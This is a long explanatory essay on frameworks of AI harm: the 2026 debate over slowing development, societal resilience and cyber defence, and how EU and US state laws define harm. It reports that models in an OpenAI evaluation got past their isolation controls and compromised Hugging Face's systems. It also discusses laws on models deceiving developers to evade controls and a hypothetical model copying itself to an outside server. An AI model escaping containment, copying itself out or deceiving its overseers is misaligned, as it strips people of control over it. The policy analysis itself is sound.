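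This is a good criticism of any claim that disempowerment is the default, but it is a little unfair to its targets. Kulveit and colleagues address whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that the changes would weaken the tools people need to do so, such as strikes, votes and protests. They also think intervention is still possible. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries.

Resistance does not guarantee a good result either. Jedlička himself expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". The disagreement is therefore about whether people organise while employers and governments still need them. A general strike is a much more serious threat to an economy that runs on human labour than to one that doesn't.

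### The 2026 argument over pace

Developers spent much of 2026 arguing in public about whether to slow down. In February Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the game, too, a developer can test alone without being overtaken only if its lead is long enough.

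In July employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees can change the payoffs in the two-developer game, even though it doesn't include them, because a company gains less from hurrying if researchers leave over safety.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had helped write the 2016 list of five safety problems, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom". He called for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed about the race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead can benefit if everyone slows down together. Amodei may still be right,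 but his company's interest is a good reason not to let him decide how fast AI develops.

Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Because companies face no penalty for breaking it, it doesn't change the payoffs in the game. Outside auditors could still help with verification if competitors or a regulator learn what they find.

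OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them gained unauthorised internet access. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the pause hurt its competitive position. The company wants common standards so that developers who take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones.

On 30 November Anthropic went further. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company had put off its next model's pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of development, until at least January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable.

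Amodei also outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his proposals, including independent evaluators inside companies, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic was prepared to wait 14 days on its own and wanted a law that might make everyone wait at least four times as long. A developer in the game would behave similarly, because waiting puts it at less of a disadvantage when competitors have to wait too.

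The delay itself fits the game less well, since a developer with the invented payoffs would never slow down alone. Perhaps Anthropic believed that its lead was large enough, feared an accident more than its competitors did, or expected to gain in reputation. Perhaps it lost very little by waiting six weeks. Nobody can tell from public statements which explanation is right, or observe what the company would have done without competitors. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, so the company could make up some of the lost time, and that Amodei promised to extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

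Evidence on the cost of slowing down is mixed. In *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, Hornstein found that some customers were uneasy about the companies' pledges. But the Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the November announcement. A broker had recommended the shares that day and they had joined a major index, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

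The same article raises a legal obstacle that the simple game leaves out. If competitors agree among themselves to slow down, the authorities might treat them as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law could remove that problem within a country, but as Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out, no authority stands above competing countries. States would have to agree on limits, monitor one another and punish violations. They have done something similar before, for example in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

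Amodei calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs. In the game, both developers act sensibly for themselves and still release untested models, which is a reason to want a fuller argument from Amodei.

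The letter, the bill and the delays are also examples of the resistance that Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios, but most of this resistance is aimed at sudden dangers such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a new model. For example, delaying the new model's training by six weeks does not stop an insurer from replacing its claims staff with an existing model.

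## Societal resilience: harm from weak defences once a capability spreads

Researchers who work on societal resilience start with the models people already have. They assume a capability will spread and ask how much harm it will then do.

1. What do they study? The people, organisations and infrastructure that a capability reaches after its release.
2. Where does harm arise? In weak defences, such as a hospital that takes months to update its software.
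3. What counts as evidence? Incident reports, tests of defences, estimates of how fast capabilities spread, and the history of earlier technologies.
4. What is the remedy? Measures that deter misuse, stop it from succeeding or repair the damage, and enough time to put them in place.
5. Who must act? Governments and the many organisations at risk, with developers supplying warnings and defensive tools.

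### From a capability to lasting damage

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps. A developer builds a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to further damage, which the paper calls impact. Refusal training and limits on access act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues call work on the other three steps adaptation, and they wanted more of it. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

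Their running example is a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write phishing emails, which trick particular employees into giving access to an arms manufacturer's files. The criminal then sells the files to a foreign state.

| Type of measure | What it reduces | In the phishing example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Attempts | The company makes staff contact details harder to find, and courts punish offenders |
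| Defend | Successful attempts | Staff get training and warnings, and need a colleague's approval to open sensitive files |
| Remedy | Damage from each success | The company keeps misleading documents among the real ones |

Punishment comes after the crime, but Bernardi and colleagues put it under avoidance because it works mainly by deterring the next criminal.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 such emails a year and 2% of them succeed (these numbers are invented). A new model then makes the emails five times as common, and the company responds with one measure of each type.

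| Situation | Emails | Successes | Cost of each | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 1,000 | 20 | £50,000 | £1 million |
| After it, with no new measures | 5,000 | 100 | £50,000 | £5 million |
| Contact details hidden | 3,500 | 70 | £50,000 | £3.5 million |
| Staff also trained | 3,500 | 35 | £50,000 | £1.75 million |
| Misleading documents also added | 3,500 | 35 | £30,000 | £1.05 million |

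Each measure alone at most halves the loss, but their effects multiply, so the three together bring it almost back to where it started. The saving would be smaller if the measures overlapped, for instance if training caught mainly the clumsy emails that would have done little damage anyway. It is also temporary, because the loss will double again if the emails do. Bernardi and colleagues therefore define resilience as society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle of assessing a threat, choosing a response, putting it in place and checking whether it worked.

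Bernardi and colleagues apply the scheme to two other kinds of deliberate attack. Against election manipulation, governments can criminalise interference, platforms can label fake content, and in extreme cases officials can rerun the vote, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done for various reasons. Against attacks on infrastructure, hospitals can keep backup power and cities can practise restarting the grid. They offer these examples to prompt brainstorming and make no claim about which would be worth the money.

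The scheme works less well for their final case, in which institutions hand more and more important decisions to AI. One remedy they suggest is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies intervene against companies. But gradual disempowerment could take away the agencies' power to do this.

A society's resilience is also hard to judge before a shock tests it. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes inferring resilience from indicators of the capacities and resources that researchers think produce it. This would at least let a government compare regions, although the indicators depend on a theory about which shocks are coming.

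### Why restrictions on models wear out

Restrictions get harder to enforce as models get cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing power. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. To supervise everyone able to build a model of a given ability, a government would have to watch ever smaller companies and eventually, perhaps, private individuals.

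Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also often remove its safety training cheaply. Some developers publish their weights, and others lose control of them. The weights of Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company offered them to researchers on request.

Finally, restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. A model that refuses to discuss virology may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease. Better defences against an outbreak would let more people use the model at an acceptable risk.

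### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for resilience is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will depend on institutions, as the effects of earlier technologies did. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

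They distinguish invention, which produces new AI methods, from innovation, which turns the methods into products, and adoption, when people start to use the products. Rapid invention doesn't guarantee rapid adoption. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but by one estimate it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now two years old, and the historical comparison is better evidence for their claim.

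They expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly detecting a diagnosis someone had already made. Failures like this make hospitals and their regulators cautious.

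Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to be controlled at deployment for a related reason. They describe losing control of AI as a two-step process in which AI becomes more capable and then gains power over the world. Technical alignment researchers mostly expect capable systems to gain power, and try to make sure the systems use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop them from gaining it. An organisation can give an AI agent access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, monitor it and shut it down automatically when it crosses a limit. Many of these measures come from cybersecurity and system safety.

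They also think it is hard for a model to prevent its own misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender works in marketing or in fraud, so a model that refuses all such requests is useless to marketers, and one that accepts them will sometimes help a criminal. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

### Resilience or restriction?

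Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They object that such policies depend on a single barrier. If someone steals a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one, that barrier fails, and a society that relied on it will have neglected its other defences. They also argue that restriction would leave a few companies in control of the technology, with many products sharing the same model and therefore its weaknesses.

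Some of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor prefer would help whatever AI turns out to be, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. Others are riskier. Open-weight models spread defensive tools and reduce concentration of power, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that wide release could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. Someone who thinks such a system is likely, and that there would be no time to change course, has good reason to oppose wide release.

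*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair point, because effects that start slowly could still become unprecedented, and the history of electricity can't rule that out. The reply still agrees with part of the essay's policy, arguing that a country facing an abnormal technology can't safely slow down its own defences.

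The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument about jobs but thought AI's unpredictable new dangers justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They concede that a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a factory before using a new tool, so slow adoption may protect workers but doesn't protect against attackers. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability.

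They ask Thompson's side where restrictions would stop. Nuclear controls work, up to a point, because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are public. If restrictions cause a delay of only a few months, a government that wants a longer one will need to license new models, then ban open ones, and perhaps limit where researchers may travel. They point out that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

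The comparison with encryption is a warning against careless restriction, but it doesn't show that every restriction fails. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call export controls on chips a modest measure, and think testing before release could give defenders useful time. The dispute is therefore mainly about open-weight models and permanent licensing. They also admit that resilience has a political weakness, because it needs legislatures, agencies, hospitals and software companies to cooperate over years. The American federal government has not been good at that, while a president can restrict a handful of companies much faster.

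A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, points out that the 2025 essay's argument against restricting who builds AI does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. A government could reject licences for developers and still punish people who make fake intimate images.

### What the authors said after the agent incidents

The 2025 essay relied on organisations to test an AI system in less important work before trusting it with anything important, so that one that took its instructions too literally would fail early. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The main model involved existed only for research inside OpenAI, and customers' caution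 about adopting a system does not prevent harm that starts in the developer's own tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and think known methods would have prevented the incident. But they don't regard the control of AI agents as a solved problem. They want more research, usable tools that put existing research into practice, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools. They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

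They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability, but their emphasis has shifted to liability and standards for a developer's organisation, which apply before a model reaches the public. These measures fit the original essay's preference for regulating conduct over restricting who may build AI, but they are closer to system safety than to societal resilience. Once agents can cause damage during testing, the company testing them needs defences as much as everyone else does.

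*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* draws a more hopeful lesson from the Morris worm of 1988. The worm was a student's experiment that got out of hand and infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet, and it led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks. An accident that does limited damage can help in this way only if people act on it, and nobody can ensure that the first serious failure will be mild.

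### Cyber defence and the value of a few months

Cybersecurity is the clearest test of the argument, because the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Hindustan Times (*‘Primarily a PR story’*) that a model that finds a weakness in a program can help a criminal exploit it or help the program's owner fix it. For years, security researchers have used automated tools that find flaws far faster than people can. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, these tools mainly strengthened defence even though they were freely available, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. The early internet is a less reassuring example, because for a while teenagers could bring down major shopping sites.

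Developers can try to give defenders a head start through staged release, and OpenAI's restrictions on Astra's cyber abilities could have a similar effect. The head start lasts until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, most likely an open-weight one. In November 2025, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put leading open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Both estimates compare models on common benchmarks, so the delay for a real attack could be shorter or longer.

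How much this helps depends on how quickly people fix software flaws. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that defenders using the new model need one month to find a serious flaw, and software makers need two months to write and test a repair. A bank then installs the repair within a month, while a hospital takes five months because it can't easily switch off its equipment.

| Delay before attackers have a similar model | Bank | Hospital |
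|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Exposed for 1 month | Exposed for 5 months |
| 6 months | Safe with 2 months to spare | Exposed for 2 months |
| 12 months | Safe with 8 months to spare | Safe with 4 months to spare |

Staged release with a six-month delay (the middle row) protects the bank but not the hospital. Persuading the developer to hold the model back for another two months would close the hospital's gap, and so would helping the hospital install repairs in three months instead of five. The hospital would still be able to install repairs faster when the next model arrived.

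The table also assumes that software makers can fix flaws as fast as they are found. Casper and Mindermann report that new models have increased the number of weaknesses found in some critical software by over 1,000%. With a 1,000% increase, a team that used to receive 10 reports a month and could fix 20 would now receive 110. At its old pace, it would have 540 unrepaired flaws after six months. AI can help to write the repairs, and if the software contains a limited number of serious flaws, new reports will eventually decline and the software will be safer than before. Until then, if models find flaws faster than anyone can fix them, attackers have a reason to exploit those flaws before they are repaired.

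Another drawback of staged release is that it leaves out some defenders. *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI*, a discussion published by Tech Policy Press, noted that Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model to help fend off the July attack. A ban on such models might have left the company less protected, at least on the day. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended. They want AI-assisted security testing for all of them, and consider existing company schemes important but insufficient.

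### Resilience in the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus sets priorities for technical research on AI safety. The first edition, in 2025, grouped this research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. The 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth area. Casper and Mindermann explain that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition after a meeting in Singapore that May, including staff of leading developers and government safety institutes.

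Its agenda for that area includes monitoring how AI systems spread, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure for tracing an agent's actions to whoever is responsible. For cybersecurity, it proposes tools that favour defenders and ways to repair critical infrastructure faster. For biological threats, it proposes that suppliers worldwide screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would make dangerous material harder to obtain regardless of what a model had explained.

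This is good evidence that resilience has become a mainstream concern, but the agreement has limits. Bengio and colleagues describe resilience as the last of several layers of protection, after training, safeguards on products and monitoring, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see downstream defences as the main protection against misuse. Someone who sees resilience as the last layer will want to spend most of the money on the earlier ones. The Singapore Consensus doesn't settle this disagreement, because policy is outside its scope. Its contributors say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Research can produce better tools for repairing software, but a hospital may still lack the money to install the repairs.

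### Harm that nobody can repair, and who pays

A remedy can only work if there is something left to restore. A company can recover from a fraud and a country can hold another election, but compensation doesn't bring back someone who died when a hospital's systems failed. A person whose face appears in a fake sexual image may never be able to remove every copy. Incidents involving such images have greatly increased, according to Casper and Mindermann, who think the main obstacle to protection is now getting companies to adopt common standards, rather than the science. Bernardi and colleagues add that some damage compounds. Mass unemployment, for example, could cause political instability that makes every later response harder.

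Where repair is impossible, society depends entirely on avoidance and defence, so their failure rate matters much more. Stopping 99% of attempts is excellent for a defence against phishing emails but may not be good enough for one against attempts to start a pandemic. Casper and Mindermann report that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and that others are close to releasing similarly capable models with open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that controls on these work with or without AI. This is a strong argument for better controls now, but a weaker one for releasing the models before those controls exist, since nobody can recall published weights.

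Resilience also shifts costs away from AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience, unlike restrictions on releases, imposes no costs on these companies. But someone has to pay for the staff training, backup power and faster repairs, and in many cases it will be a school or hospital that had no say in the release and earns nothing from the model. Those that can't pay will be the easiest targets, a kind of inequality familiar to researchers in fairness and justice.

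Liability would make developers pay some of the cost, but it is hard to enforce when a criminal has modified an open-weight model and left no record of it. Public money could cover the rest, and some of it could come from AI companies. The 2025 essay suggests that governments consider taxing them to support journalism and the arts, which AI has harmed, and a similar tax could pay for a hospital's security staff.

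## How laws build in different ideas of harm

Legislators have to define a harm before they can make a company prevent it, report it or pay for it. The definition usually commits them to a particular framework, because it determines what companies look for. For example, a developer that has to report deaths will keep different records from an employer that has to explain why it rejected job applicants.

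A hypothetical hiring tool shows how much depends on how a law defines harm. A developer sells access to a large general-purpose model, and a vendor uses it to build a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. An employer with offices in Dublin and Denver receives 1,000 applications for a bookkeeping job, runs them through the tool and interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores. The tool lowers scores for gaps in employment. One applicant, who spent two years caring for her father, ranks 400th and never hears from a person. Every component has worked as designed, but women take breaks like hers more often than men, so the tool will probably turn away more women.

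### Uses and models in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains two ideas of danger. The first depends on what people use AI for. The Act bans a few uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work (with exceptions for medicine and safety), and classes others, including recruitment, as high-risk because they could damage health, safety or fundamental rights. Equal treatment is a fundamental right, so the Act recognises the bookkeeper's complaint.

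Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market (here, the vendor). It has to manage risks for as long as the tool is in use, examine its data for bias, keep logs, and design the tool so that a person can oversee and overrule it. A system safety engineer would find most of this familiar. The vendor also has to report serious incidents, which under the Act include breaches of fundamental-rights law, so unlawful discrimination could be reportable even if nobody was physically hurt. But for recruitment tools, the vendor checks its own compliance, with no outside assessor.

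The Act's second idea of danger, systemic risk, depends on the model. It covers large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties resemble the safety policies that developers write for themselves, except that a regulator can fine a company for neglecting them.

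Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a regulator can check it early, whereas nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. Computing power would be a poor basis for regulating the screening tool, because a much smaller model could harm the bookkeeper just as much.

### What the Code of Practice leaves to developers

On paper, systemic risk is broad. It covers large-scale damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance published in July 2025, is more selective. Developers that sign it have to assess four risks for every model in the class:

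- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The Code also gives examples of other risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health and concentration of power. Developers have to consider these, but they judge for themselves whether any is a systemic risk of their model. A developer that decides discrimination is not a systemic risk doesn't have to assess it further. In practice, this makes further assessment optional for most of the harms that concern researchers in fairness and justice.

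A decent argument for the division is that a test before release can show a good deal about whether a model could help to build a weapon, but much less about whether it will be unfair to job applicants, which depends on the tool, the employer and the job. The high-risk rules are meant to deal with uses like hiring. The argument is weaker where the bias comes from the model itself, since a vendor may be unable to find the cause or remove it. The argument also assumes that the high-risk rules apply, which they currently do not.

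### What the 2026 amendments delayed and added

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties six days before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the stand-alone group includes AI in employment. The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

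For some products the delay could last much longer. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exception is a system intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Selling one copy in time exempts later copies of the same design. If the vendor first sells its tool in November 2027, it could still be selling the unchanged version years later without examining its data for bias. Software rarely stays unchanged for long, but the exemption gives the vendor a reason to delay replacing an old model with a better one.

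The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Until December 2027, therefore, the Act requires the developer to find out whether its model could help someone make a weapon, but the vendor has no duty under the Act to check its tool for unfairness to women. Older European laws on equal treatment and data protection still give the bookkeeper some protection, but to use them she would first have to find out what had happened.

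The main addition is a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system made for this purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider hasn't installed reasonable safeguards. The European Union lists refusal training, filters and ways to report misuse among the possible safeguards. A deployer, meaning an organisation or professional who uses the system, breaks the ban only by using it to make such material.

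This is a very different idea of harm from systemic risk, because harm to one person is enough to count. A ban also suits a harm that is nearly impossible to repair once copies have spread. The Act's duties don't cover purely personal use, so the ban leaves out a teenager who makes a fake image of a classmate, and criminal law has to deal with that case.

A smaller change addresses the conflict between privacy and bias audits by letting companies that sell or use AI process sensitive data, such as records of ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must show that other data wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The employer could use this permission to check whether its shortlist disadvantages a particular ethnic group, but the text explicitly imposes no obligation to do so.

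### Three state laws about catastrophe

American states have mostly put these two ideas of harm into separate laws. California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of "frontier" models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The first of these laws, *California SB 53* (2025), has applied since January 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's law both take effect on 1 January 2027, and the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk are virtually identical.

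California's version defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

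Suppose the screening tool unfairly costs 40,000 people $30,000 each in lost wages. The law would not count this $1.2 billion loss, because lost wages aren't property damage, the losses come from thousands of separate decisions, and unfair scoring isn't on the list. A law against rare disasters has to exclude most ordinary harm to be workable. Still, Illinois's law is called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and it does nothing for a job applicant. Brian Chen's worry that the word "safety" would narrow the debate seems justified here.

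The laws rely mainly on public disclosure. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for breaking it, which gives some legal force to company policies that used to be only promises. But developers still write their own frameworks, and the risk of fines gives them reason to promise less. The law also protects whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. That could help with the ignored warnings that Kroll and colleagues describe.

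California also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. California recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
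- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last category of reportable incident, in which a model deceives its developer, covers a hazard that hasn't yet caused harm. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually result in harm. Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server and an engineer deletes the copy an hour later. Unless the model deceived its developer, the state may never hear about it. A system safety engineer would want that report more than almost any other, because it might explain how to prevent the next escape. Developers must also send the state assessments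 of catastrophic risk, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), but these only partly fill the gap. They cover a developer's internal use of its models, but they deal with what might happen and needn't describe each near miss.

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits start in January 2028 and that fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These audits are legally required, unlike the outside audits in the voluntary White House accord. But the auditors check compliance, so they could accurately report that a developer had fully followed a weak policy. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, even the higher fine is less than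 0.6% of that revenue.

The three states may matter more than their number suggests, because they account for about 40% of the American AI market by lawmakers' estimate (Dougherty, 2026), and a developer is unlikely to write a separate safety policy for each. The computing threshold is a bigger weakness than the small number of states, because less and less computing is needed to reach a given level of ability. The California Legislature acknowledged in its law that models from smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, could pose significant catastrophic risk in future and might need further legislation.

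### Colorado's retreat from a duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado instead regulated decisions. Its 2024 AI Act would have made companies responsible for preventing algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mostly gives people rights to information and review. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports. It covers decisions from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

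The law applies when software "materially influences" an important decision about someone's job, home, education, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. Ranking and scoring both count, so the screening tool is covered. If the bookkeeper had applied to the Denver office, she would have these rights:

1. Before using the tool, the employer has to give notice that it does so. A prominent link near the application form is enough.
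2. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it has to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played.
3. If she asks, it has to tell her how to correct inaccurate personal data.
4. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The right to correct data doesn't help her much, because it covers facts but not scores or predictions, and the two-year gap in her employment is real. Human review is more promising, because Colorado defines it unusually well. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, look at the primary evidence (her application) and understand the tool's limits, and may not simply default to its score. These requirements come close to the conditions that Dobbe sets for anyone who is supposed to control a system, and they give the reviewer much more than the Uber operator in Tempe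 had.

The strength of the right depends on the words "commercially reasonable". The employer rejected 950 people without an interview. If one in ten asks for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the employer needs about 32 hours of a trained person's time, which is probably affordable for one vacancy. An employer with 200 such vacancies a year would need more than three full-time reviewers and would have good reason to argue that this was not commercially reasonable.

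Enforcement is weak. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and usually has to give a company 60 days to correct a violation first. The Colorado General Assembly gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an extra employee. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that individuals can't sue under the law and that many of the industries most likely to automate decisions are exempt. Hospitals, for instance, are largely exempt except as employers, so if a care-management tool ranked a patient too low, the patient would get little more than a general notice that the hospital uses advanced technology.

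The law does leave the bookkeeper one strong remedy. She can still sue for discrimination under older state law, and the court has to divide the blame between the employer and the vendor according to their fault. Neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. But she would have to suspect discrimination first, and a letter about her own application doesn't show how other women fared. The old duty would have required the companies, which have the data, to look for such patterns.

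Lawmakers in California have also tried to stop employers from firing people based only on an AI system's decision. Their proposal locates the harm in the absence of human judgement. It would protect people who already have a job, but not applicants whom an AI tool kept from getting one.

### Who owes the bookkeeper what

The same rejection creates different duties for each company, depending on the law.

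| | EU AI Act | Colorado | Frontier-developer laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Assess systemic risks; from December 2027, agree in writing what information and access the vendor gets | Document the model if it was marketed or contracted for such decisions | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents |
| Vendor | From December 2027, manage risks, check data for bias, keep logs, design for human oversight | Document uses, limits and types of training data; announce important updates | None |
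| Employer | From December 2027, follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, inform applicants | Give notice, explain rejections, offer correction and human review | None |

Europe also divides supervision between the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the model, and national authorities, which supervise tools that unrelated vendors build on it. If a tool's unfairness comes partly from the model and partly from the vendor's instructions to it, each authority sees only part of the problem. From December 2027, the developer and the vendor will need a written agreement, which is meant to address this. The 2026 amendments added fines for companies that fail to make one, but the fines can't apply before then.

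The arrangement is easier to avoid if there is no vendor. A recruiter might paste the applications into an ordinary chatbot and ask it to rank them. Under the AI Act, the employer has then turned a general product into a high-risk one and, once the high-risk duties begin, takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer would normally have to help, but it is excused if it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. In Colorado, a developer has no duty to document a model that it didn't market, configure or sell for such decisions, and the employer has to pass on only what it receives from the developer. A line in the terms of use can therefore mean that the employer owes the bookkeeper an explanation it can't provide.

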